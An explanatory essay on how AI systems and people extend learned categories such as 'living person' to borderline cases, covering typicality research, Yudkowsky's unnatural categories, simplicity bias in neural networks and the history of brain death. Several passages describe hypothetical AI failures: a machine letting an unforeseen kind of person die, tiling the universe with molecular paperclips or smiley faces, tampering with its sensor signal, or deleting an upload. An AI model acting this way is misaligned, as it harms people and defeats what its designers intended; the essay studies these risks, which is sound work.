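# Human and machine categories: agreement on typical cases, disagreement on borderline ones

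## What are typical cases, borderline cases and value transfer?

A category is a group of things that people treat as the same kind, such as birds, vehicles or living people. The things in a category are its members, and its boundary is what separates them from everything else. People learn most of their categories from examples rather than definitions, and so do many artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Such a system can agree with people about every ordinary bird or vehicle and still disagree with them about an unusual one. How much that matters depends on what people use the category for. It could matter a great deal if they use it to tell a powerful machine what to protect or never to harm, and the machine has learned the category's boundary for itself.

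Categories save effort. In *Principles of Categorization*, the psychologist Rosch explains that to call an animal a bird is to treat it as equivalent to other birds for the purpose at hand and as different from everything else. This works because some features tend to occur together. Wings occur with feathers more often than with fur, so anyone who sees the wings can guess at the rest. But Rosch thinks that most categories, perhaps all, lack clear-cut boundaries. This seldom causes problems in daily life. Rosch borrows a comparison from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which two neighbours know whose land they are standing on even if nobody has marked the exact line between the plots.

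### Typicality and membership

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested the older view that every category has a short list of features which all its members share, and that every member belongs to the same degree. They worked with 400 psychology students and six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They chose 20 items from each category, ranging from the best examples to the worst, such as from chair to telephone for furniture and from car to elevator for vehicles. Each student saw six items and had a minute and a half to list the attributes of each.

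In four of the categories, all 20 items shared only one attribute, and in the other two they shared none. Even the universal attributes did little to mark a category's boundary, since people eat fruit but also eat many other things. Each category was held together by many attributes that some members had and others lacked. Rosch and Mervis then scored each item by counting how many items in the category had each of its attributes and adding up the counts. Other students had already rated the high-scoring items as good examples, so a typical member is one that has a lot in common with the rest.

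These ratings are fairly stable. Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, asked students to rate items from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). Among furniture, a chair averaged 1.24 and a picture 5.32. Among birds, a robin averaged 2.16 and a chicken 4.32. The averages correlated with those Rosch had published five years earlier, at 0.92 for furniture and 0.71 for birds. Typicality also predicts behaviour. Rosch reports that people are faster to confirm that typical items belong to a category and name them sooner when listing its members, and that children learn them first. Most important here, people agree overwhelmingly about which items are good examples, even in categories whose boundaries they dispute.

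Typicality differs from membership, so a low typicality rating does not make something a borderline case. A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but it is wholly a bird. Rosch points out that one can call a penguin "technically" a bird, while the same remark about a robin sounds wrong. Even categories with exact legal definitions have typical members. Some British citizens are more typical than others, as Hampton (2024) observes in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, but the less typical ones are no less British.

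Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, proposes that typicality and category membership both depend on an item's similarity to the category's typical members. Typicality keeps rising as similarity rises. Membership stays at zero while similarity is low, climbs steeply around a threshold, and then levels off at one. Robins and penguins are both past the threshold for birds, but robins are further past it and therefore more typical.

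Small changes to a category's threshold or feature weights can reclassify borderline cases while leaving clear ones unchanged, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone scores vehicles on four features: 0.4 for carrying people or goods, and 0.2 each for travelling freely from place to place, having a motor and having wheels. Anything that scores at least 0.55 counts as a vehicle. A car scores 1.0 and a lamp scores 0. An elevator and a sled each score 0.6, so both count as vehicles. If the threshold rises to 0.65, neither does, but the car is still a vehicle and the lamp still isn't. If the threshold stays at 0.55 but 0.1 of weight moves from the motor to free travel, the sled rises to 0.7, the elevator falls to 0.5 and is no longer a vehicle, and the car still scores 1.0.

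Suppose each feature takes a value between 0 and 1, and let *d* be the sum of the absolute differences between two people's feature weights. Their scores for any item then differ by at most *d*. If they share a threshold, they can disagree only about items that score within *d* of it. Small differences in weights or thresholds can change how borderline items are classified, but not typical ones.

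Real judgments roughly follow this pattern. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton analyzed typicality ratings and yes-or-no membership decisions that McCloskey and Glucksberg had collected for 482 items in 17 categories. The share of people answering yes rose with typicality along the S-shaped curve that the threshold picture predicts. Hampton traced some of the exceptions to unfamiliar items and to associations unrelated to the category. Biological kinds also depart from the pattern. People rate a whale as more typical of fish than its membership warrants, and a seahorse as less typical, apparently because they defer to biologists about membership but judge typicality by resemblance. Rosch also warned against inferring from typicality ratings how the mind stores categories. The threshold picture is Hampton's theory, and it is a useful approximation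 for everyday categories.

### Three kinds of borderline case

A borderline case is an item whose membership is unclear to one person, disputed between people, or never yet considered.

Sometimes a person cannot decide whether a category applies. A man 180 cm tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him exactly does not help. People also change their minds. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, reports that participants who classified the same atypical items again some weeks later gave a different answer as much as 25% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates cases that further inquiry could settle from cases that no inquiry could. In its example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese works out his body mass index and, if still in doubt, consults a weight-for-height chart. If every possible test leaves the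 question open, the trouble probably lies in the concept of obesity and not in her knowledge of her son.

In a disputed case, people can each be quite sure of their answer and still disagree. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes two ways this happens. People may set different thresholds for a word, as a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old do with "old". They may also choose or weigh features differently, which is common with words like "intelligent" that cover several qualities. Égré considers much of this disagreement permissible, meaning that neither speaker has misunderstood the word. People disagree in this way about whether an elevator is a vehicle; 54% of those Hampton asked said that it is.

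There are also cases that nobody has thought about. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann wrote about these in 1945 and called the phenomenon "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019) discuss his examples in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. One is a creature that looks and behaves like a cat until it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a cat with remarkable properties or something else. A less fanciful example is "mother". Speakers could long take for granted that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. When technology separated the two roles, past use of the word didn't determine which woman was the mother.

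Waismann distinguished this from ordinary vagueness by how people can deal with it. Anyone can make "tall" precise by fixing a height, but gaps of the "mother" sort can't all be closed in advance, because nobody knows where they are until a case turns up. The repair is then often easy. According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers can decide the case one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Some open texture may remain even then.

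An item can be both unclear and disputed, as the elevator probably is, and a case that nobody had considered often becomes disputed as soon as it occurs. The distinction is still useful in practice, because researchers can find unclear and disputed cases by asking enough people about enough items. But a survey, or a set of examples used to teach a machine, can't include an unconsidered case until somebody thinks of it.

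### Value transfer

Value transfer means getting a machine to pursue or respect what people value by stating it in categories the machine has learned. To make a machine obey the instruction "protect living people", designers would first have to give it the category "living person", which may be hard to define in writing. When Hampton interviewed people in depth about eight everyday categories, only half had any feature that every member must have, and the people could not say which features those were. Written rules also run into cases their authors did not foresee, as traffic law did when electric scooters arrived.

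So the designers show the machine examples of commuters, sleeping infants and patients in hospital beds, labelled as living people, and of corpses, statues and dogs, labelled as not living people. Égré describes how a typical classifier learns from such examples. Training adjusts the system to reduce its errors on them. Its inner layers pick out features, and its last layer turns them into a score for each category, which becomes a probability. Somebody still has to choose how high the probability must be for an item to count as a member, and that choice depends partly on what is at stake. If missing a living person would be much worse than a false alarm, the designers will choose a low threshold.

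The machine then sorts thousands of new commuters, infants and statues without a mistake, and the designers give it the instruction. It now protects whatever falls within its own category. Later it encounters a brain-dead patient on a ventilator, or a mind copied into a computer. The examples may have included nothing similar, but the machine will still produce a score. If the score is too low for a being that people would have counted, the machine can let that being die while still following the instruction. If the score is high for something nobody meant to include, the machine may put that thing's safety ahead of a person's comfort or freedom. In both cases the machine has not malfunctioned, and testing it on ordinary people would not have revealed the problem.

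### When the machine's picture of the world changes

A wider problem than a misplaced category boundary is that the terms used to state a goal can disappear altogether. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent (anything that acts in pursuit of a goal) whose goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number according to how desirable it is. The rule can only refer to states in the agent's model of the world, which de Blanc calls its ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the old rule may no longer apply to anything. In his example, an agent taught classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all, so it is unclear what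 the agent should now try to do.

De Blanc looks for a translation from the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that the agent can judge a new state by the old state it corresponds to. The translation should depend on how the two models behave and not on the labels of their states. He therefore searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce as accurately as possible the other's predictions of what will follow from an action and what the agent will then observe. He rejects the alternative of defining the goal over the agent's own sensor readings, which stay the same whatever the model, because designers care about what happens in the world and an agent that values only a signal may tamper with it.

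He tried this on a very small case. An agent models a corridor as having four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five. The best translation found in ten runs matched each end position, and each position next to an end, to its counterpart in the old model. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner positions. The translated goal still gave full value to the right-hand end and none to any other position.

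However, an end wall is about as typical a case as a corridor has, and the agent can see it directly. If the goal had been to stand one step short of the right-hand end, the same translation would give full value to the new fourth square and about 0.5 to the middle one, a borderline case that did not exist in the old model. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and presented it as a starting point. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical when they are large. It also starts from a model that the designers wrote and understood, whereas a machine that learned "living person" from examples may have a category that nobody can identify by inspecting the machine's internals.

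People also revise their picture of the world, and they somehow apply their existing values to the new picture, though not always in the same way as one another. A machine that acts on those values has to apply them acceptably in cases that its examples never covered and that people may not have settled. How closely must its categories match human ones, on borderline cases as well as typical ones, before people can safely use those categories to state what they value?

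## Why would categories that match on typical cases differ at the edges, and why would values depend on the difference?

In August 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that agreement on typical cases is not enough. His first example was the word "poison", which covers hemlock, cyanide and viper venom but not carrots, water or oxygen. Nobody could tell which substances are poisons by examining the substances alone, because poisons are defined by their effect on people. Roughly, a substance is a fatal poison if it puts a person who takes it into a state we classify as "dead". Whether a substance does this seems to be a question of fact. Living people differ from dead ones in many ways at once, so an experiment will normally show whether a substance kills.

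Yudkowsky then compares two poisons. One destroys a kidney, which is dangerous but not fatal, since people can live with one kidney. The other destroys nearly all the neurons in the brain, leaving only enough to keep the body breathing while a hospital feeds it. Most people would call the second poison fatal. Yet each poison destroys an organ and leaves a breathing body, and a physiologist could describe both outcomes completely without deciding which is a death. Yudkowsky explains that we distinguish them because we care far more about brains than about kidneys. We also use the word "fatal" to make choices, and anyone forced to swallow one of the two would pick the kidney poison.

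Almost everyone agrees about those two. Yudkowsky's harder case is Terry, a patient based on Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. Terry's cerebral cortex has mostly turned to fluid, but her body still breathes. If someone had removed and burned her brain, Yudkowsky thinks we would have to say that Terry had died. But her brain is badly damaged and still there, so it is unclear whether the poison killed her or injured her, and whether switching off her life support would be murder. A scan can show how much cortex is left, and a mirror test can show that a chimpanzee recognizes itself and Terry does not, but neither result can answer these questions until people agree on which facts matter morally.

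Yudkowsky calls "dead" and "person" unnatural categories, meaning that their boundaries depend sensitively on the values of whoever draws them. *Value-laden*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, calls a category value-laden if nobody could reliably find its boundary without knowing a great deal about what people want.

### Paperclips and smiles

This problem arises even with a trivial goal once a machine pursues it for its own sake. People can usually tell whether an odd object is a paperclip by trying to hold papers together with it, because that is all they want from paperclips. Yudkowsky imagines designers who value paperclips in themselves. They show a machine many paperclips and near misses, such as staples and glue sticks. The machine forms a category and classifies further test items just as the designers would. They then make "paperclip" its goal.

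Later the machine becomes far more capable and considers making paperclips the size of molecules. The designers never labelled one, because the idea had never occurred to them. If it had, they would have hesitated and then decided that these were not real paperclips. The machine's category includes them, so it fills the universe with them. Yudkowsky hints that telling the machine to ask its designers would not easily solve the problem, since the machine would also have to learn the category "ask".

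A second essay from that month, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, raises the same worry about a more serious goal. It responds to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than any human and would hardly make so crude a mistake. But suppose the training examples are some smiles, labelled yes, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled no. A category that includes molecular smiley faces fits those labels perfectly, and so does one that excludes them. The machine will adopt one or the other depending on how it generalizes, but the correct category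 depends on what the designers want.

Yudkowsky gives a sharper example, using photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Such photographs could not teach a machine whether switching off Schiavo's life support is murder. Nobody in ancient Greece lay breathing on life support with a largely destroyed brain, so whoever labelled the photographs never had to weigh the considerations her case raises, and the labels don't reflect them. Adding more photographs from ancient Greece would not help, though adding examples can expose an ordinary training mistake. In a story that Yudkowsky retells but doubts, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it learned to spot cloudy weather because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. A few pictures of tanks in sunshine would have exposed that error, since everyone knows what a tank is.

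The argument rests on four claims. First, agreement on typical cases is compatible with many different category boundaries. Second, accurate prediction does not determine which boundary to use. Third, what we value depends on which boundary is used. Fourth, a capable machine will encounter or create cases whose classification depends on the boundary.

### A category with three features

We can check how much typical cases leave open by counting the possibilities in a small example. Suppose a machine describes everything with three yes-or-no features: a breathing body, a working brain and human biology. An upload, a mind copied into a computer, counts as having a working brain because the program does the same job. The three features allow eight combinations. To teach the machine the category "living person", the designers label three of them: a healthy person, a stone and a corpse.

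| Example | Breathing body | Working brain | Human biology | Living person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stone | no | no | no | no |
| Corpse | no | no | yes | no |
| Brain-dead patient on a ventilator | yes | no | yes | no label |
| Human brain kept alive outside its body | no | yes | yes | no label |
| Upload | no | yes | no | no label |
| Dog | yes | yes | no | no label |
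| Engineered organism that breathes but has no brain | yes | no | no | no label |

A rule for the category gives one answer for each row, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, leaving 32 after three labels. All 32 agree with every label the designers have given the machine. They split evenly on each unlabelled row, because fixing the answer for that row leaves the four other unlabelled rows free, and 2⁴ = 16. So 16 rules count the brain-dead patient as a living person and 16 do not, and the 32 rules also split evenly on the upload. Testing the machine on more healthy people, stones and corpses would not eliminate any of the 32.

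Extra features make the problem much larger. Yudkowsky's February 2008 essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* points out that *n* yes-or-no features produce 2ⁿ combinations and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules for classifying them. Forty features give more than a trillion combinations. A learner that treated every rule as equally likely would have to see the label for each combination, because it could infer nothing about one combination from the labels of the others.

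This count leaves out inductive bias, the tendency of real learners to favour some rules over others before they see any labels. Inductive bias lets them easily handle cases that the count alone would leave undecided. Without it, a machine would be as undecided about the dog as about the upload, and in a more detailed example, it would be undecided about the next healthy person who was slightly taller than the last.

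Limiting the kinds of rule a machine can use is one form of bias. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* uses the example of learning which days are good for tennis from four facts about the weather. There are 24 kinds of day and therefore 16,777,216 possible rules. Only 109 remain if each rule must either be a list of required conditions, such as "warm and humid", or reject every day. If each example eliminates about half of the remaining rules, seven examples are enough to find the right one, as long as it is among the 109, which do not include rules such as "sunny or warm".

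The same restriction would cut the 32 rules for "living person" to six, ranging from "breathing body" alone to all three features together. Four of the six exclude the brain-dead patient and five exclude the upload. The restriction therefore raises the odds that the upload is excluded, although nobody has said anything about uploads.

### What a preference for simple rules changes

Neural networks can represent nearly any rule, but they strongly favour simple ones. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on rules with seven yes-or-no features. The networks saw the right answer for 64 of the 128 combinations and had to classify the other 64. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ rules fitting the labels did no better than chance. The networks did much better when the true rule was simple, because they start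 with random settings, which are exponentially more likely to produce a rule with a short description than a long one. Complicated rules are exponentially more numerous, and in networks that learn well the two effects roughly cancel. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simplicity, the networks did significantly worse on simple rules.

Language models show a similar preference for simple rules when they learn from examples in a prompt. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one rule the answer was the value of the first feature, and in the other it was the majority value of three different features. GPT-4 classified new cases by the first feature, but it followed the majority rule when the examples fitted only that rule. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) tested several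 language models on number concepts and found that they were more successful at learning concepts with shorter logical descriptions. People also find logically simple concepts easier, which is some reason to expect people and machines to extend their categories in similar ways.

For "living person", a preference for simplicity narrows the 32 rules to the two that use a single feature, "breathing body" and "working brain". ("Human biology" fails because the corpse has it.) These two rules are equally simple, but they disagree about four of the five unlabelled cases, including the brain-dead patient and the upload. They agree only about the dog, which both classify as a living person.

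The designers would soon notice that and label the dog "no". Sixteen rules then remain. None of them uses only one feature, and just two use a pair: "breathing body and human biology" and "working brain and human biology". These two rules still classify the brain-dead patient differently, but both exclude the upload. The designers only wanted to correct a mistake about dogs, but because the machine favors short rules, their correction also leads it to classify uploads as not people.

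The simplest rule also depends on the features a learner starts with. A machine with a single feature for "breathes or thinks" could use that feature alone as its rule, and it would count both the brain-dead patient and the upload as living people.

The machine's category may also lack the feature that matters most to people. Arbital describes programmers who teach a machine the category "person" using people, rocks, shoes and cats as examples. They never think of a cryonically suspended brain, which is frozen in the hope of reviving it later. By many physical measures, such a brain is more like a rock than a person. Someone who wants to avoid harming thinking beings would presume it is a person until shown otherwise, for reasons that were not used to sort the earlier examples.

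In the table above, the frozen brain would share a row with the corpse, so the machine would exclude it because of the corpse's label. The designers could separate the two by adding a fourth feature, "could be conscious in future". That doubles the number of combinations to 16, and 8,192 rules now fit the original three labels. The healthy person has the new feature and the stone and the corpse lack it, so it becomes a third one-feature rule alongside "breathing body" and "working brain". All three rules are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity would not lead the machine to choose the new one.

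A strong preference for simplicity can also make a learner miss exceptions that people care about. Of the networks that Mingard and colleagues compared in detail, the one most strongly biased toward simplicity usually learned a rule simpler than the true one, and it did poorly when the true rule was very complex. These were small networks learning artificial rules, so the result is only suggestive. But if Yudkowsky is right that many separate concerns give a category like "person" a complicated boundary, this bias would do worst on that kind of category.

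### Could the categories stay purely predictive?

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the facts do not single out one boundary as correct. Writers on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of his essays, have debated how much, if at all, values should influence categories. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), Zack Davis argued that categories are for making predictions, such as Rosch's guess that an animal with wings has feathers, and that a bad boundary makes those predictions worse.

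Suppose objects come in two equally common clusters, one centred on the measurements 1, 2 and 3 and the other on 2, 4 and 6. Someone who finds that a new object's first measurement is 2 correctly expects the others to be near 4 and 6. A person who had truly merged the clusters into one category would have to expect the averages, 3 and 4.5. Anyone who claims to use the merged category but predicts 4 and 6 is still distinguishing between the two clusters.

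Davis accepts that people's interests determine which features they look at. Dolphins resemble fish in shape and habitat, so a sailor who groups them with fish will correctly expect fins, but would be wrong to expect eggs, which 97% of known fish species lay. Grouping dolphins with fish and grouping them with mammals both reflect real similarities, and one may suit a person's purposes better. But Davis rejects moving a boundary for reasons unconnected with prediction, such as refusing to call a pill poisonous because its manufacturer might sue. A later essay, *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, responds to the complaint that only specialists care about ancestry. It defends grouping animals by descent because ancestry predicts so much else about an animal.

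The opposing view comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who held that people make categories to serve their purposes. In the forum discussion *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others*, a defender of Alexander recalls his example of a King Solomon who had one ministry for water animals and another for land animals, and would have had no use for a ministry of mammals. The commenter adds that this does not make the choice of categories completely arbitrary. Both camps therefore agree that people select features according to their purposes, and that the world then determines which groupings are useful.

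That common ground is enough for Yudkowsky's argument. A brain-dead patient has a heartbeat and digests food, as living people do, but will never speak or make plans again, like the dead. Each similarity supports good predictions. Someone deciding whom to protect must choose which similarity counts, and better predictions will not settle which one to choose. Davis's own pill example allows that most possible minds would never bother to predict what a pill does to a human being.

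A designer who accepts all this could still keep values out of the machine's categories. The machine would learn only predictive categories, such as "breathing", "brain activity" and "likely to recover", and people would specify separately how it should treat each combination. They could then decide what to do about a breathing body with almost no cortex without first settling whether Terry is really alive. This approach is sensible because it makes the moral choice explicit.

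Stating the values separately does not make the choice any smaller. Predicting everything about all eight rows of the table would still not determine which of the five unlabelled ones the machine should protect. The statement of values would have to specify whether to protect each one, and 32 such statements fit what the designers have said so far. The boundary is therefore still open, but in the goal rather than the category.

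Mistakes are also harder to notice in a goal than in a prediction. A machine that expects dolphins to lay eggs will eventually see one give birth and can correct itself. But if its goal wrongly leaves out uploaded minds, nothing it sees will contradict that goal, because it can predict an upload's behavior correctly and still delete the upload.

An example on Arbital is a machine that has to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5% rise in thyroid-stimulating hormone probably does not matter, but a 5% rise in serotonin that changes the patient's mood probably does. A machine could predict both changes perfectly without knowing which one is important. *Humean degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) makes the same point about asking a machine to report the important effects of an action, because identifying those effects depends on the asker's preferences. Sometimes, though, a cruder boundary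 is good enough for the designers' purposes.

Arbital suggests having the machine minimize all side effects and check the remaining ones with a person. "Any side effect" includes everything people care about and much that they don't, but it is far easier to specify than only the side effects that matter. As a result, the machine will also try to avoid harmless changes. Using an overly broad category works less well for "living person", where it could mean keeping thousands of bodies on ventilators while patients who could recover go without.

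### How much of the argument survives

The counting argument is correct, but it shows only that people and machines could differ on borderline cases. How often they do depends on how similar their biases and features are. If both prefer simple rules, they should agree on many unlabelled cases. But that shared preference gives no reason to expect agreement where two simple rules conflict, as with the brain-dead patient, or where people's answer depends on something that never varied in the examples, as with the frozen brain.

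The claim about values also holds, though not for every category. "Kidney", "neuron" and "breathing" can be based on what helps prediction and serve everyone well. Deciding what a machine should protect or produce requires value judgments, and putting those in a separate statement only changes where they are made.

The point about ancient Greece is weaker now than it was in 2008. It still holds for photographs labelled "living" and "dead", but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments about Schiavo and about what makes a life worth protecting. Their training data therefore contains the considerations that Yudkowsky thought would be missing. In a case that nobody has discussed, a model still has to extend those considerations itself, and it might do so differently than people would.

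A machine does not need superintelligence to meet the open cases. Ventilators and feeding tubes produced patients like Terry decades ago, and any machine that helps to run a hospital will encounter some. The molecular paperclips require a more capable machine, one that can make almost anything and searches hard for whatever satisfies its category with the fewest resources. Unlabelled cases would then no longer be rare, because the machine would manufacture them.

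## What happens to our categories in brain death, uploads and modified organisms?

People have been creating borderline cases for decades without help from a capable machine, mostly by accident. A new technique separates features that used to occur together, as happened with "mother", and it becomes unclear whether the old word applies. Mechanical ventilators did this to "dead". Gene editing and stem-cell research are doing it to "dire wolf" and "embryo", and copying a mind into a computer would do it to "the same person". These cases are a good check on Yudkowsky's argument because they show what people appeal to when they agree on the facts but still disagree about the word.

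### Brain death

For most of history the heart, lungs and brain failed together. The brain dies within minutes if it gets no blood, and breathing stops if it gets no signals from the brain. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes how ventilators changed this in the mid-twentieth century. Hospitals began caring for patients who had a pulse and warm skin but whose brains had permanently stopped working.

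The old rule counted such patients as alive. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), by the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, describes the case of an Arkansas couple who were in a car crash in 1957. The husband died at the scene, and the wife died in hospital 17 days later, reportedly without waking. Someone argued in court that they had died at the same moment because the crash had left both without the power to will anything. The Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the claim and treated it as common knowledge that a person who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead.

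The Harvard committee wanted doctors to drop that rule. It proposed that a patient in an irreversible coma is dead if the patient does not respond even to intense pain, does not move, makes no effort to breathe during three minutes off the respirator, and has no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, then repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later. They should declare death before turning off the respirator. Otherwise, the committee warned, they would be turning it off for a person whom the law still considered alive.

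The committee's factual argument was that a stopped heart had been a good enough sign of death only because the brain soon died too, and that ventilators had changed this. But it gave two practical reasons for needing a new definition. Comatose patients were a burden on their families, on hospitals and on people waiting for beds, and the old criteria caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. Clinton adds that US courts did not establish a family's right to stop life support until 1976, so in 1968 doctors had no generally accepted way to take a comatose patient off a ventilator unless the patient was classified as dead.

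Also in 1968, surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a man with a severe brain hemorrhage, without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death and lost in 1972, on the grounds that Tucker was already dead because of the state of his brain. By then Kansas had passed the first law recognizing brain death, and other states followed with different wordings, so a patient could be legally dead in one state but alive in another.

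The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, a model law for states to adopt, dealt with this by counting a person as dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. Clinton counts 37 states that have enacted it, and every state now recognizes brain death in some form. The drafters chose not to explain why two different conditions both count as death, because they expected a philosophical argument to reduce support for the law.

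The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected to the act because they wanted the law to treat all death as death of the brain, with a stopped heart serving only as evidence of it. They insisted that a standard must be adequate in every case. The presidential commission that supported the act thought the gaps were narrow enough to accept. This disagreement was much the same as the one about machines, which also concerns whether a definition is good enough if it works nearly all the time.

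#### Three views of what death is

The act follows the whole-brain view. Its original biological justification was that the brain keeps the body working as a unit, so a body without a working brain is only a collection of organs preserved by a machine. That justification has not held up well. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, it became clear during a recent attempt to revise the act that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death. Some brain-dead women have continued to carry pregnancies.

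On the higher-brain view, a person dies when consciousness is permanently lost, even if the brain stem still drives the lungs. The philosopher Robert Veatch defended this view in the 1970s because he thought consciousness was what mattered about being human. Terri Schiavo breathed without a ventilator, so she was legally alive until her heart stopped, but Veatch's view would count a patient in her condition as dead if the loss of consciousness was certain and permanent. Critics replied that a frog survives the removal of its cerebrum, and they saw no clear reason why a human should be different. Another critic, Elizabeth Linehan, said nobody can be sure that a partly working brain has no consciousness, and that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than the reverse. Her second point would still apply if everyone accepted Veatch's definition, because it is about the consequences of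 error.

On the circulatory view, a person is alive until the heart and breathing stop for good. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) notes that people who hold this view include some Orthodox Jews, Buddhists, Muslims and Christians. Some doctors reach a similar position without religious premises, because a body that fights infection and grows seems to them a living organism.

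Some recent philosophers still count brain-dead patients as dead but give a different reason. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* defines a person's death as the irreversible loss of moral status, so brain-dead patients can be dead in the sense that matters socially while their remains are still biologically alive. *When does life end?* defines death for medical purposes as the permanent loss of the capacity to have interests. Both definitions openly depend on a value judgment, and their defenders can accept everything biologists have learned about brain-dead bodies that survive for a long time without changing their minds about who is dead.

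#### Jahi McMath

In December 2013 doctors in Oakland, California, declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain dead after complications from surgery for sleep apnea. Her parents objected because, as *Re A (A Child) and the United Kingdom Code of Practice* recounts, they believed as Christians that death comes when the heart stops, and hers was still beating. A judge ruled that she was dead under California law but allowed the hospital to release her, still on a ventilator, through the coroner. Her family took her to New Jersey, the only state that exempts patients from brain-death declarations on religious grounds. More than two years later she was still on life support in an apartment there, according to *Informed consent for the diagnosis of brain death*. Her heart stopped in June 2018, and New Jersey then issued a second death certificate, four and a half years after California's.

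So McMath's legal status depended on which state she was in. But people also disagreed about the facts of her condition, not only about where to draw the boundary between life and death. The neurologist Alan Shewmon concluded that she later regained minimal consciousness and had never been brain dead. In his account, blood flow too low to detect had kept parts of her brain intact. If he is right, the California declaration was wrong even by the whole-brain standard. The law professor Thaddeus Pope thinks her doctors followed the accepted procedure properly, but that it cannot show that every brain function has stopped. Shewmon's conclusion remains contested, and nobody has proved beyond doubt that any patient has regained consciousness after a brain-death diagnosis.

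#### What the public thinks

Siminoff, Burant and Youngner (2004), in *Death and organ procurement*, surveyed 1,351 Ohio residents by telephone. They described one patient who was brain dead, one in a coma, and one in a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient can breathe and open their eyes but shows no awareness. According to *A scoping review of the perceptions of death*, 86% of respondents considered the brain-dead patient dead, 57% the comatose one and 34% the vegetative one. US law counts only the brain-dead patient as dead, so many respondents' answers were closer to Veatch's view than to the law.

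Some of this was confusion. *Many people still misunderstand "brain death" and its relation to organ donation*, a summary of the same survey, reports that 28% thought brain-dead patients can still hear. But 34% were willing to donate the organs of at least one patient they had classified as alive, so for them, classifying a patient as alive did not settle what doctors could do.

In *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025) tested more directly whether better information produces agreement. They showed 1,386 Americans a two-minute video about brain death, then gave them a five-question quiz, on which they averaged 4.4 correct answers. Participants then read about a brain-dead patient whose family insisted that death comes only when the heart stops. Although 81% correctly answered that the patient was legally dead, 42% thought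 the hospital should have to continue treatment, and 24% would request it for themselves.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is not due to ignorance. In the quiz, 87.5% correctly answered that brain-dead patients never recover. Even if everyone who got this wrong was among the 42% who wanted the hospital to continue treatment, at least 29% of all participants wanted this while knowing that recovery was impossible. Some of them may have wanted to respect the family without thinking the patient was alive. Either way, teaching them more about the brain would probably not change their answer.

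#### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the 1980 act, began trying to revise it in 2020. One problem was that the standard examination does not test the hypothalamus, a small brain region that controls hormones and the body's water balance. The hypothalamus still works in some patients who meet every test for brain death. Read literally, the law does not count those patients as dead, because it requires the loss of *all* brain functions. In 2023 the American Academy of Neurology reaffirmed that doctors may declare them dead anyway.

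A draft of the Uniform Law Commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023) offered two alternatives. One kept the existing wording, and the other required permanent coma and permanent loss of both brain-stem reflexes and the ability to breathe unaided, which is close to what doctors test. The commissioners could not agree and paused the work later that year, so the old law remains in force, along with a medical guideline that Fitzsimmons and colleagues think contradicts it.

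Replacing "irreversible" with "permanent" moves the boundary between life and death. A loss is irreversible if nobody could undo it, but the neurologists call it permanent if it will not be undone, partly because doctors have decided not to try. Whether a patient is dead can therefore depend on what other people intend to do.

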